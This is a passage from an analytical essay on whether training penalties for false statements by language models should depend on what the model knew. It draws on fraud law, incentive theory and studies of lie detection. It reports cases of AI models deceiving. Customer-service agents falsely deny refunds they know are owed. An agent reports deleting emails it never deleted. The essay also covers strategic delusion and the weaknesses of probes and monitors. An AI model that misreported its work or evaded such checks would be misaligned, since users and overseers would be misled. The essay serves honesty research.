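English law already had something like strict liability for some statements in 1889. Lord Bramwell pointed out that a seller who guarantees a fact is liable if the guarantee fails, and a buyer can sometimes cancel a contract over a material misstatement even without fraud. The directors' lawyers added that someone who breaks a contract only has to make good his words, while a fraudster has to bear all the consequences of the lie. Fault therefore affects how much a speaker owes for a false statement, as well as whether he owes anything. Lord Herschell thought that people perhaps ought to be able to sue over carelessness in a prospectus too, but said that Parliament would have to change the law. English law has since allowed claims for many careless misstatements.

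Fraud, as the law defines it, is narrower than misreporting. Derry, one of the directors, knew that the Act required the Board's consent, but he testified that he did not think of this when the company issued the prospectus. A reminder would probably have brought out the truth, which makes his statement close to a misreport, yet it was not fraud. Mistral's slip about the Java Trench is similar. A designer who copied the fraud standard exactly would not penalise such slips, although they are among the easiest errors for a penalty to correct.

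Judges, like developers, cannot observe beliefs, so Herschell asked whether a reasonable man with the directors' knowledge, and their means of getting more, might well have believed what they said they believed. He noted that General Hutchinson, who obviously knew the terms of the Act, had made the same mistake in his report to the Board of Trade. Herschell also looked at the grounds for a belief to judge whether anyone really held it, since some alleged beliefs are too baseless to be sincere.

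This works because judges know a good deal about how people think, but they have no such experience of language models. Few people would have predicted that an instruction to be factual and precise would make Mistral change its answer from the right ocean to the wrong one. A developer who wants to know what a model believed has to test that model rather than rely on what a reasonable speaker would have thought.

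### Reasons not to find out

A rule that punishes people only if they knew the truth gives them a reason to avoid learning it. Herschell's answer to the crudest form of avoidance was that a speaker who shuts his eyes to the facts, or deliberately does not look into them, has no honest belief and is as guilty as a liar.

The US Supreme Court defined this *wilful blindness* more exactly in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, then asked an attorney to look for conflicting patents without mentioning the copying. Pentalpha was liable for leading others to infringe SEB's patent only if it knew about the infringement. The Court held that wilful blindness could satisfy this requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) explains that the defendant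 must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. IPBiz's *J. Kennedy a minority of one in Global-Tech decision* (2011) quotes Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent, in which he objected that a person can think it highly probable that an act infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not.

The requirement of deliberate action is hard to apply to a model, because training can make a model avoid finding something out without deciding to. Bottman and Oblomkov gave their models a fixed reward for calling code correct without checking it. If such a reward makes a model stop looking for bugs, the model benefits from its ignorance as Pentalpha did, but it may never have made a choice like Pentalpha's decision to keep silent with its attorney. A designer who wants the model to look for bugs has to penalise it for not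 looking, whatever the cause.

People also avoid inconvenient knowledge in less blatant ways. The economist Steven Shavell studied the incentives in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), and Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise and extend his argument in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Shavell considers someone whose activity may be dangerous or safe, and who can find out which before deciding how many precautions to take. Under strict liability, this person pays for the precautions and for any harm. Better information therefore saves them exactly as much as it saves society, so they have the right incentive to get it.

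Under negligence, whether people have a reason to find out about a risk depends on the details of the rule. A court may treat the failure to find out as negligent, which gives people a strong reason to inquire. Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can make people seek too much information, because those who learn how much care they owe, and take it, avoid liability altogether. All these results leave out insurance, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle show can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability. People have the clearest reason to stay ignorant when ignorance is a complete excuse.

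Penalizing only misreports makes ignorance a complete excuse. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a misreport loses 10 and an ignorance error loses nothing. A model that doesn't know the answers guesses right 10% of the time and averages 0.1 points. After learning the answers, it gives them 90% of the time and slips on the other 10%, so it averages 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Its reward falls even though its accuracy rises from 10% to 90%. Letting it abstain for 0 points would not help, since an uninformed model would still earn more by guessing.

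In general, let $p$ be the chance of a right answer before learning and $h$ the chance afterwards, and let $L_i$ and $L_m$ be the penalties for ignorance errors and misreports. Learning raises the reward only if

$$h - (1-h)L_m > p - (1-p)L_i.$$

Under a uniform penalty, this holds whenever $h$ is greater than $p$. In the example, it also holds if the penalty for each ignorance error is more than about 0.22 points. A designer can therefore penalise misreports much more heavily than ignorance errors without rewarding ignorance, as long as ignorance errors are still penalised.

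The analogy with Shavell's injurer is weak for facts learned in pretraining, because a model doesn't choose its pretraining data. The analogy is closer for models that can run a search, open a file or check a calculation before they answer. Reward affects how often they do so, and a model may learn to leave a file unopened if that lets it avoid penalties.

### Punishing accidents

In Massachusetts, a man who shoots to kill and misses can expect roughly five to ten years in prison, while a man who shoots only to frighten but kills someone gets a mandatory life sentence. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) begins with this contrast, then tests whether ordinary people also punish others for bad luck.

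In their game, one player split $10 with another by choosing and rolling one of three dice. Four faces of the selfish die gave the roller everything, one produced an even split, and one gave everything to the other player. The second die usually produced an even split, and the third usually gave everything away. The choice of die showed which split the roller wanted, even when the roll produced a different one. The other player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the roller's earnings, at no cost. The experimenters carried out these responses in only one game in ten, and told both players so, to make fair choices look sincere rather than driven by fear of losing money. Thirty pairs played, and each responder committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result.

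Responders gave more weight to the result of the roll, which depended on luck, than to the roller's intentions, even though the choice of die made those intentions plain. A selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Five responders gave the same amount whatever happened. Of the other 25 people, 11 reacted to the result alone, 14 reacted to both the result and the choice of die, and none reacted to the choice alone.

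A dislike of unequal shares accounts for about half of the effect of a selfish result. When another 30 pairs used a single die with equal chances, so that the roller had no choice, a selfish result lowered the response by $2.17. The other $2.12 of the effect appeared only when the roller had some control. In a third version, the first player picked the split, and a selfish split lowered the response by about $5.77, close to the sum of the separate effects of intention, inequality and control.

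Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish accidents to teach care. The lesson is worth teaching only if the person can influence what happens next time, which would explain why control matters. They add that judging by results also protects against deception, since people can misrepresent their intentions. Both explanations are conjectures. The players were anonymous and met only once, so they had no reason to teach each other a lesson, and the researchers suppose that habits from repeated dealings carried over into the game. The experiment shows how people punish, but doesn't test whether punishing that way improves behaviour.

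If the conjecture is right, it supports penalising ignorance errors wherever the model can abstain. A model that lacks the fact can still choose whether to assert anything, much as the roller could choose a die. Where the format forces an answer, the model is like the player with a single die, and it can learn little from a penalty on its guess. Deception is another reason for a uniform penalty, because a model then gains nothing by making a misreport look like ignorance.

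Intentions may matter more when people choose a partner than when they punish. *To Punish or to Leave* (2015) describes an experiment adapted from the same game, with two dice. Some participants could punish or reward the roller, and others could keep the same roller for the next round or switch to a new one. The researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both intention and result, but that the choice of partner would depend on intention alone, because intentions are a better guide to future behaviour than accidents are.

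Developers both adjust a model with rewards and decide whether to release it. Evidence of what the model knew could matter a great deal for the release decision even if it were never used to set the reward. A model that misreports what it knows on 1% of questions may be less trustworthy than one that errs from ignorance on 5%, if the misreports are on questions where a false answer does the most damage.

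### Feedback as a comment

People also use reward and punishment to communicate. Someone training a dog says "good dog" to comment on what it has just done. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) explains that if a robot treats praise as points to collect, it may find a loop of behaviour that keeps earning praise without ever finishing the task. Earlier researchers had therefore proposed reading feedback as a comment on an action, but they assumed that the comment depended only on the action, whoever performed it.

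MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants had to train it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. On its first two walks it crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or followed the best route, depending on the group. On the third walk every dog took the detour. For the first step of that walk, the average response was +9.8 from people whose dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 from those whose dog had always taken the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had followed the best route. On average, people praised the step only if they had seen the dog do worse before.

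The researchers explain the pattern with the advantage, the quantity that GRPO estimates by subtracting the group's average score. They write it as

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following the policy throughout. Feedback that tracks the difference between the two fades as the learner masters a task, is larger for larger improvements, and can favour a mediocre action early in training but oppose it later. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that uses a trainer's responses directly as the advantage, and taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to a learner whose only input was raw pixels from the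 game Minecraft.

The responses to the dog match the advantage only loosely. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of about zero when it takes the detour again, but these dogs got the harshest average response. Dogs that had previously followed the best route should have got the harshest response, but theirs was milder. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment mainly supports the broader claim that feedback depends on what the learner has done before. Perhaps the trainers were also impatient with a dog that failed to improve.

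The advantage resembles fault, as the GRPO example showed, but it depends on what a model usually says, which can differ from what it knows. Suppose two models each name the right ocean in half of their attempts. One is guessing between two oceans, and the other knows the answer but gives the wrong ocean half the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong answer from either model has an advantage of −0.5. A model that gives the wrong ocean every time gets no correction, even if it knows the right one. People generally blame a practised liar more than someone who lies once, but relative reward penalises a rare wrong answer more than a habitual one.

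To give feedback that exactly matches the advantage, a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, trainers estimate the policy by watching the learner. A language model's policy is easy to estimate, because a computer can sample eight answers in moments, but it is harder to establish what the model knows.

Children and models also take in feedback differently. A child who hears "you knew better than that" can separate the reason from the scolding. An ordinary reinforcement learning update gets a number, and the reason for it can affect training only through the pattern of rewards over many answers. A designer who wants rewards to teach the difference between honest mistakes and misreports therefore has to score them differently.

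### Judging the statement without the belief

*Truthful AI* argues in detail for a standard that leaves out belief. Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and their co-authors wanted outsiders to be able to enforce the standard, and they doubted that outsiders could establish what an AI system believes. A developer who wanted a system to lie could make it difficult to interpret. Training can also push a system to become harder to interpret if undetected lies earn more reward. Responsibility can also be lost when a system has many parts. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be false, and an AI system could likewise produce falsehoods without any part asserting something it disbelieves.

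They also describe a loophole called *strategic delusion*. If training rewards a false statement but requires the system to believe what it says, the system can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer might even change the belief temporarily, each time the system has to make the claim. This is a serious objection to penalising only misreports, because once a model loses its true belief, its misreports become ignorance errors and the penalty no longer applies. Something faintly similar happened to Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, whose activations shifted towards the false verdict although nobody had rewarded that shift.

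To apply their standard against negligent falsehoods, a judge first decides whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false, and then whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised this with the information available at the time. Suppose a system selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have answered more truthfully about the same hats, even if only by saying "I don't know". If the similar systems all have the same reason to exaggerate, judges may have to build their own system for comparison.

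The standard ignores how capable the particular system is, because otherwise a company could escape liability by deploying a system that seemed too weak to know better. This is a version of Shavell's problem, with the company in place of the person who would rather not find out. Other speakers' statements also serve a different purpose than in 1889, when General Hutchinson's mistake helped to show that the directors were sincere. Under *Truthful AI*'s rule, better answers from comparable systems show that this one should have done better, whether or not it was sincere.

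DeVilling makes a similar argument from philosophy, that a judge can assess an assertion by the evidence behind it without attributing any mental state to the speaker. If a model gives a delivery date without access to shipping records, it has asserted something without grounds. A judge who knows what data the model had can establish this without a theory of what it believed.

A developer training a model is better placed than an outside judge to tell what the model believes. Developers can ask the model the same question many times, examine its activations and control which documents it is given. *Truthful AI*'s doubts about verifying belief therefore apply less strongly to training than to court, although a model can still learn to defeat the developer's checks.

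Comparing a model with other systems is also a poor way to decide how to update it, though it may be a good way to hold companies responsible. If most models have learned a fact and one has not, that model's false answer counts as negligent, but a penalty cannot teach it the fact. The judgment is still useful to the developer, who can supply a source or retrain the model.

The main reply to *Truthful AI* is that misreports and ignorance errors need different remedies, as the effect of Simhi and colleagues' instruction suggested, and a developer cannot tell which remedy to use from a rule that ignores belief. This is a sound argument for finding out what the model knew. It is a weaker argument for unequal penalties, because errors can need different remedies without needing different penalties, and a uniform penalty already pushes a model towards the truth when the truth is its next most likely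 answer.

*Truthful AI* also suggests a way to grade statements without considering belief. Each claim gets an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the degree to which it is negligently false is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})^a,$$

where a larger $a$ puts more weight on gross falsehoods. With $a = 1$, ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 count as much as one complete falsehood. With $a = 3$ they count one hundredth as much. The formula is meant for evaluating whole systems, but a designer could use it to set penalties. It would punish an innocent howler more than a subtle lie, which is reasonable if the aim is to limit how far statements stray from the facts and a poor choice if the aim is to discourage lying.

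### Blame and effect

A penalty can be justified by desert, the idea that the speaker has done wrong and ought to suffer for it, or by incentive, the idea that the penalty will lead to better statements in future. Legal arguments about fraud rely on both. A false finding of fraud is unjust to an honest person. Lord Bramwell was glad to clear "five men of good character" of a charge that he thought unfounded, and Herschell warned against calling careless people fraudulent.

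The moral objection to punishing people who could not have known better mostly does not apply to training a model. A developer can make an answer less probable without holding that the model deserved anything, just as an engineer can recalibrate a faulty gauge. *Truthful AI* argues similarly that, in regulation, high standards would have smaller downsides for AI systems than for people, partly because protecting people's freedom to speak seems more important.

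The objection to harsh penalties for ignorance errors may still hold on practical grounds. Directors who faced ruin for every careless sentence might publish less and leave out true things that investors need to know. The corresponding risk in training is that a model will falsely claim ignorance. Bottman and Oblomkov's heaviest abstention penalties made a model decline problems it had always solved. A designer can therefore have good reason to penalize ignorance errors lightly without any view about what a model deserves.

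Incentives can also justify charging more for some misreports. Suppose a false statement gains a model $g$ points from an approving user or a lenient grader, and a check catches it with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $L$. The falsehood stops paying when

$$L > \frac{g}{q}.$$

If a falsehood gains the model 1 point, a penalty of 2 cancels that gain on average when the check catches half of the falsehoods, and a penalty of 10 does so when it catches a tenth. *Truthful AI* explains that calculated falsehoods may be harder to catch because a system that adapts to each user can lie to people who know little about a subject and tell the truth to people who would notice a lie. Errors made from ignorance don't single out uninformed people in this way.

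The deterrence argument supports a heavier penalty only for misreports that benefit the model and that checks tend to miss, which are fewer than all the false statements made with the truth available. Mistral gained nothing from answering "Pacific Ocean", for example, and a check against an atlas would catch that answer as easily as an honest mistake. The argument also assumes that the model responds to the penalty by giving up the falsehood, not by becoming harder to catch.

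Deterrence works differently on models and on people. The law relies largely on threats. Most company directors never face a fraud trial, but they know they could. Mohamadi and colleagues found that announcing a penalty hardly changed what leading models did, whereas training with one changed a model's behaviour a great deal. A designer therefore has to apply a knowledge-dependent penalty many times in training before it can have much effect, each time relying on an estimate of whether the model knew the truth.

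The model must also be able to tell misreports from ignorance errors while it is answering. Kaplow and Shavell, in a passage quoted by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, argue similarly that measuring harm accurately after an accident cannot influence people who had no idea of the likely harm when they acted. A model with no sense of which facts it knows could respond to a finely graded penalty only by becoming bolder or more cautious about everything, much as Jha and colleagues' Granite model did. But *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* reports that some models keep a usable signal of what they know even after training has led them to bluff. Such models could use that signal to respond to a penalty that distinguishes misreports from ignorance errors.

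## Establishing what the model knew

A developer who wants to penalize misreports more heavily has to decide, for every wrong answer, whether the model knew the truth. The tests for this range from asking the question again, which takes almost no effort, to reading the model's activations, which requires labelled data and access to the model's internals. These tests rely on different definitions of knowledge, so the same false answer can be an ignorance error by one test and a misreport by another.

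### Asking the same question again

This way of splitting errors comes from the same experiment that found Mistral's mistake about the Java Trench. Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question. For one, the model took its most probable token at every step (a *greedy* answer). For the other five, it drew tokens at random at a *temperature* of 0.5, a setting that makes probable tokens even more probable. The researchers counted the model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if none were, and they left out everything in between.

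Models then got known facts wrong 4% to 12% of the time after an instruction to be accurate, and 11% to 24% of the time after three sample questions with false answers. The extra line telling the model to be factual also corrected a few of the ignorance errors. Simhi and colleagues' explanation was that their test had probably classed some known facts as unknown.

Suppose, for example, that in ordinary sampling a model gives the correct answer, "Indian", 30% of the time and answers "Pacific" the other 70%. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which lowers "Indian" to about 16%. The greedy answer is wrong, and all five sampled answers are wrong 43% of the time. In those cases, the test would classify the model as not knowing a fact that it gives in 30% of ordinary samples.

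In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) returned to the same three models and reported that only 3.4% to 5.3% of questions fell in the middle. Leaving those questions out therefore looks harmless, but the share is probably this small partly because the low temperature makes the six answers agree more often. Without the false sample answers, the models got 3% to 14% of known facts wrong.

*HACK* also checks the labels with a method that does not depend on questioning the model. The researchers averaged the model's activations over wrong answers and over right ones, then added the difference to its activations as it answered. This *steering* supplies no facts about the question, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors from ignorance, which is good evidence that the labels are meaningful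 on average. But steering would be a poor test of a single answer, because it fails to correct roughly four out of five errors where the model had the fact.

Many methods for training models to abstain judge what the model knows from one answer per question. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that this counts a lucky guess as knowledge and a badly formatted answer as ignorance. They fitted a probe to separate the questions labelled known from those labelled unknown and found that the two groups overlapped widely. They then kept only the quarter of the training questions farthest from the probe's dividing line. A Llama model trained on these scored 77.1 on a measure that combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones, compared with 74.4 for a model trained on an unfiltered selection. The gain is modest, and it comes from discarding the hard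 cases, which a training penalty has to handle.

A model's confidence in a wrong answer is weak evidence of whether it also knows the right one. Confidence is easier to measure than knowledge, and a model should be more confident about what it knows. But both *HACK* and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describe models that give a false answer with high certainty although they know the true one.

### Rewording the question

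Repeating a question misses any fact that its wording hides, as when the instruction to be precise hid what Mistral knew about the Java Trench. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim (2026) counts a fact as accessible if some equivalent wording brings it out without changing the model's parameters. If no wording works, the fact is either absent or out of reach. Kim does not try to determine which, arguing that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a fact.

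Kim used this test to audit recent papers on hallucination and found that most had mixed the two kinds of error, so their success rates do not show which kind their methods reduced.

If a model is said to know a fact whenever it answers correctly on some wording of the question, lucky guesses can count as knowledge. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each wording will get the answer at least once in 20 wordings 64% of the time. Some rewordings also give the answer away, such as "Is the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean?" A designer can instead require the right answer on most wordings, but that test will miss facts the model gives correctly on only one or two.

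### Removing the reason to misreport

A sales assistant that gains by overstating a product may do so however the customer phrases the question, so the natural test is to ask again when nothing is at stake. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, does this on 1,500 examples. It asks for each fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts it adds two indirect questions, because a belief should also affect related answers. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller who wants to see the capital to Paris. A second language model records what the tested model claims in each reply, and a program compares the neutral answers with what the tested model said under pressure.

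If the model's neutral answers conflict, MASK records that the model has no belief and does not count its statement as a lie, even if it would usually have given the right answer. MASK also ignores lies of omission. It relies on its prompts to create an intent to mislead and does not test for that intent, so a model that treats a request for a persuasive press statement as a writing exercise gets the same label as one that means to deceive.

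The automatic labels are fairly accurate. They were right 86.4% of the time on 150 examples that the researchers checked by hand. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. An error rate of about one in seven may do little harm when comparing models, but it is high for a penalty that applies to single answers.

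Another problem arises only in training. MASK assumes that the model has no reason to misreport its belief when the question is neutral. Once a developer uses the neutral answers to set penalties, the model does have a reason, because if it contradicts itself in those answers, it is recorded as having no belief and avoids the heavier penalty.

Developers can be more certain that a model knows a fact if they supply it themselves. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, cast models as customer-service agents and gave them a written policy and the customer's record. Before the customer appeared, they asked the model whether the customer was entitled to something, such as a refund. They then gave the model a private business reason to deny it. They scored only conversations in which the customer was owed something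 and the model had said so beforehand. Across 18 models, the agents made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations, and in 69% when explicitly instructed to deceive. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 made no false claims, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of its conversations.

The preliminary question covers only the entitlement, so if the model invents a fee or a deadline, the test cannot show whether it knew the claim was false. Liu and colleagues assess such claims separately by comparing them with conversations where the model had no incentive to deceive.

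Agents that use software leave a log, which can be used instead of the preliminary question to establish what the model knew. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested nine models on simulated errands across email, shopping and other applications. A language model judge compared what each agent told its user with what the agent had seen by then. If an agent ran code, the output could count as knowledge only from the next turn. In one errand, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An agent that admitted such a failure would not count as deceptive. By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 25% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 2% and Claude Opus 5 in none.

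The log shows what the model received, but the model may not have taken all of it in. An agent that received an error message, lost track of it ten turns later and left the failure out of its report would look deceptive, although its mistake is closer to forgetting. Asking the agent a neutral question about the failed step, at the point where it wrote the report, would help to distinguish forgetting from deception.

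### What a probe can show

Behavioural tests can find only what a model is able to say. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, looks for knowledge that never gets that far. It defines knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

An answer's score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, and facts are hidden to the extent that the probe is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did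 so in all eight.

Over about 1,700 questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first but a thousand attempts never produced it. The researchers used only one wording of each question, so a rewording might have brought out some of these answers. If no rewording would bring out an answer, a test based on the probe would class an ignorance error as a misreport.

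A probe shows that information is *decodable*, meaning that a separately trained classifier can recover it from the model's activations. Finding out whether the model's own computation uses the information takes an intervention such as steering. Even information the model uses may not count as a belief, at least on Ren and colleagues' account, because a belief must also guide answers to related questions. And a model that believes the truth but states a falsehood may not intend to mislead anyone.

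It can also be unclear what a probe has learned to detect. The labels on its training statements record the facts, not the model's beliefs, so the probe could score well by detecting any property that correlates with truth in those statements. *Inside-Out* raises the possibility that a probe that classifies single statements well is detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, so Gekhman and colleagues made their probe rank the alternatives. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) describe earlier work in which probes confused falsehood with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations.

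The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised both empirical and conceptual objections in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Zhang and colleagues cite them as a warning against treating a probe's score as direct access to what a model believes. The warning applies to a small experiment in which Liu and colleagues measured how strongly two models' activations leaned towards "yes, the customer is entitled". Honest and deceptive prompts gave similar readings at the customer's question, but the deceptive prompt gave a lower one just as the reply began. Since that prompt told the model to deny the entitlement, the lower reading may show only that the model was about to say no. Liu and colleagues decline to call their measurement a measure of belief or intent.

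A developer could still use probes to set penalties even if they detect a signal that only accompanies misreporting, as long as it does so reliably. The results so far suggest that this reliability depends heavily on the kind of lie. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of datasets by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on several kinds. Moustafa and colleagues trained a simple probe on other material, mostly plain fabrications, and tested it on four of these datasets with a Mistral model. The table gives the AUROC, the share of pairs in which the probe scores the lie above the honest response.

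| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is a human or an AI | 84% | 100% |
| The user's gender, which it has orders to keep secret | 56% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice answers on hazardous subjects | 31% | 82% |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 13% | 95% |

A score of 13% is much worse than guessing. The probe had found a real difference between lies and honest replies but had it reversed. At its ordinary cutoff, it caught 99% of the lies in the top row and almost none in the bottom row. The missed lies are false claims of ignorance, which a designer who rewards abstention most needs to catch. According to Moustafa and colleagues, the original benchmark showed the same reversal in a much larger Llama model.

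The right-hand column shows that the information was present in the activations. Its probes benefited from reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, but they benefited more from being trained on labelled examples of the same lies. A developer training a model does not know which lies it will start telling. Training a probe on more varied lies did not solve this, since one trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best on any of the four datasets.

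The probes in *AgentDecept* vary in the same way. With the false-alarm rate set at 2% per honest turn, they caught 56.8% of the runs containing an outright false claim, but 35.9% of deceptive runs when concealment and evasive wording also counted as deception. These figures are based on fewer than 40 deceptive runs. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, as it processed transcripts written by Gemini models. They may be good for auditing, but they cannot show what Gemini knew because they don't use its activations.

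### How many flags are right

Even a detector that works equally well on every lie can produce mostly false alarms if misreports are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 wrong answers are misreports. That share is plausible for trivia, because the rates in *HACK* imply that when Llama was instructed to be accurate, about 10% of its errors on one set of questions and 5% on the other were on facts it knew. A detector that catches 90% of misreports flags 45 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 950 ignorance errors, it adds 19 false alarms, and about 70% of its flags are right. If it flags 40% of them, it adds 380 false alarms, and only about 11% of its flags are right.

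In general, if $\pi$ is the share of wrong answers that are misreports, $r$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If an ordinary wrong answer loses 1 point and a flagged one loses 10, a misreport loses 9.1 points on average with either detector. An ignorance error loses 1.18 points with the better detector and 4.6 with the worse. With the worse detector, misreports still lose about twice as much as ignorance errors, so some of the intended incentive remains. But nearly nine-tenths of the extra penalty falls on ignorance errors, and this changes when the model should guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the model should guess when it is more than 54% confident under the better detector, but only when it is more than 82% confident under the worse. The worse detector therefore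 turns a penalty meant for misreports into a heavy penalty on guessing, which is likely to produce more false claims of ignorance.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. The runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of honest turns, and these errors were independent, it would flag 28% of honest runs of that length. If 50 of 1,000 such runs contained a false claim and the detector caught 56.8% of those 50, only about a tenth of the runs it flagged would contain a false claim. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would raise that fraction.

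The same detector's flags are correct much more often where misreports are common. If half of 1,000 wrong answers are misreports, 69% of the flags from the detector that flags 40% of ignorance errors are correct. A heavier penalty is therefore easier to defend in settings such as the customer-service conversations, where the model is given the policy and has a reason to misstate it, than on trivia, where most wrong answers come from ignorance.

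To find $f$, a developer needs wrong answers that are certainly ignorance errors. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that a model should be unable to answer. The questions cover invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, values missing from a supplied document, and obscure facts, which a model may happen to know. Şenol and colleagues state that they classified questions as unknown by rule, without observing any model's knowledge. A developer could leave out the obscure facts, run a detector on the false answers to the other questions, and count its flags. Some of those flags might be hard to dismiss, though, because a model that describes an invented person in confident detail has no true answer to withhold but may well have registered that it was making one up.

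## Rewards that depend on whether the model could answer

Most tests of what a model knew need extra questions, labelled data or access to the model's internals. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers already produces what a rough test needs, because the model writes several answers to each question and a grader marks them. If any answer is right, the model evidently could answer the question.

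In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a reward on this test. The model answers each training question eight times, and a larger language model compares the answers with a reference. The question counts as solvable if at least one answer is right, and as unknown otherwise.

| Answer | Reward if the question is solvable | Reward if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | – |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |
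| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model. The samples at each step come from the current model, so the estimate stays up to date during training.

A wrong answer receives the same penalty in both columns, and only the score for abstaining changes. The rule therefore penalises false claims of ignorance, but it never penalises a misreport more than an ignorance error. A wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know" on a solvable question, but 2 points worse on an unknown one. Relative to abstaining, the rule penalises ignorance errors more than errors the model could have avoided, which is the reverse of the legal standard for fraud. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the model trying wherever it might succeed.

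One right answer in eight attempts is a weak test of knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options will pass it 90% of the time. If a model gets a question right on 10% of attempts, the question will count as solvable in 57% of groups and unknown in the rest, so the same "I don't know" earns −1 at one step and +1 at another.

The estimate can also miss real ability. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use a similar reward and work out how much a group without a right answer can prove. If all $K$ samples fail, then with 95% confidence the chance of success on each attempt is at most

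$$1 - 0.05^{1/K},$$

which is 31% for eight samples, 17% for sixteen and 9% for thirty-two. They use sixteen, and they describe the result as an estimate of what the current policy can produce, which leaves open whether the model's parameters contain the knowledge.

### Results on search questions

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google. They compared their method with two fixed rewards and with the untrained model, which they told to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

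| Training reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| The full KARL method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

Gao and colleagues report a 38.6% fall in errors, meaning 38.6 percentage points, from 55.3% to 16.7%. This is a relative fall of about 70%.

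Whether KARL beats the fixed three-way reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, KARL is better when $L$ is below 1.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other model in the experiment, KARL gave 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so $L$ has to be below about 0.75. If one wrong answer cancels one right answer, the fixed reward is better for Qwen on these questions.

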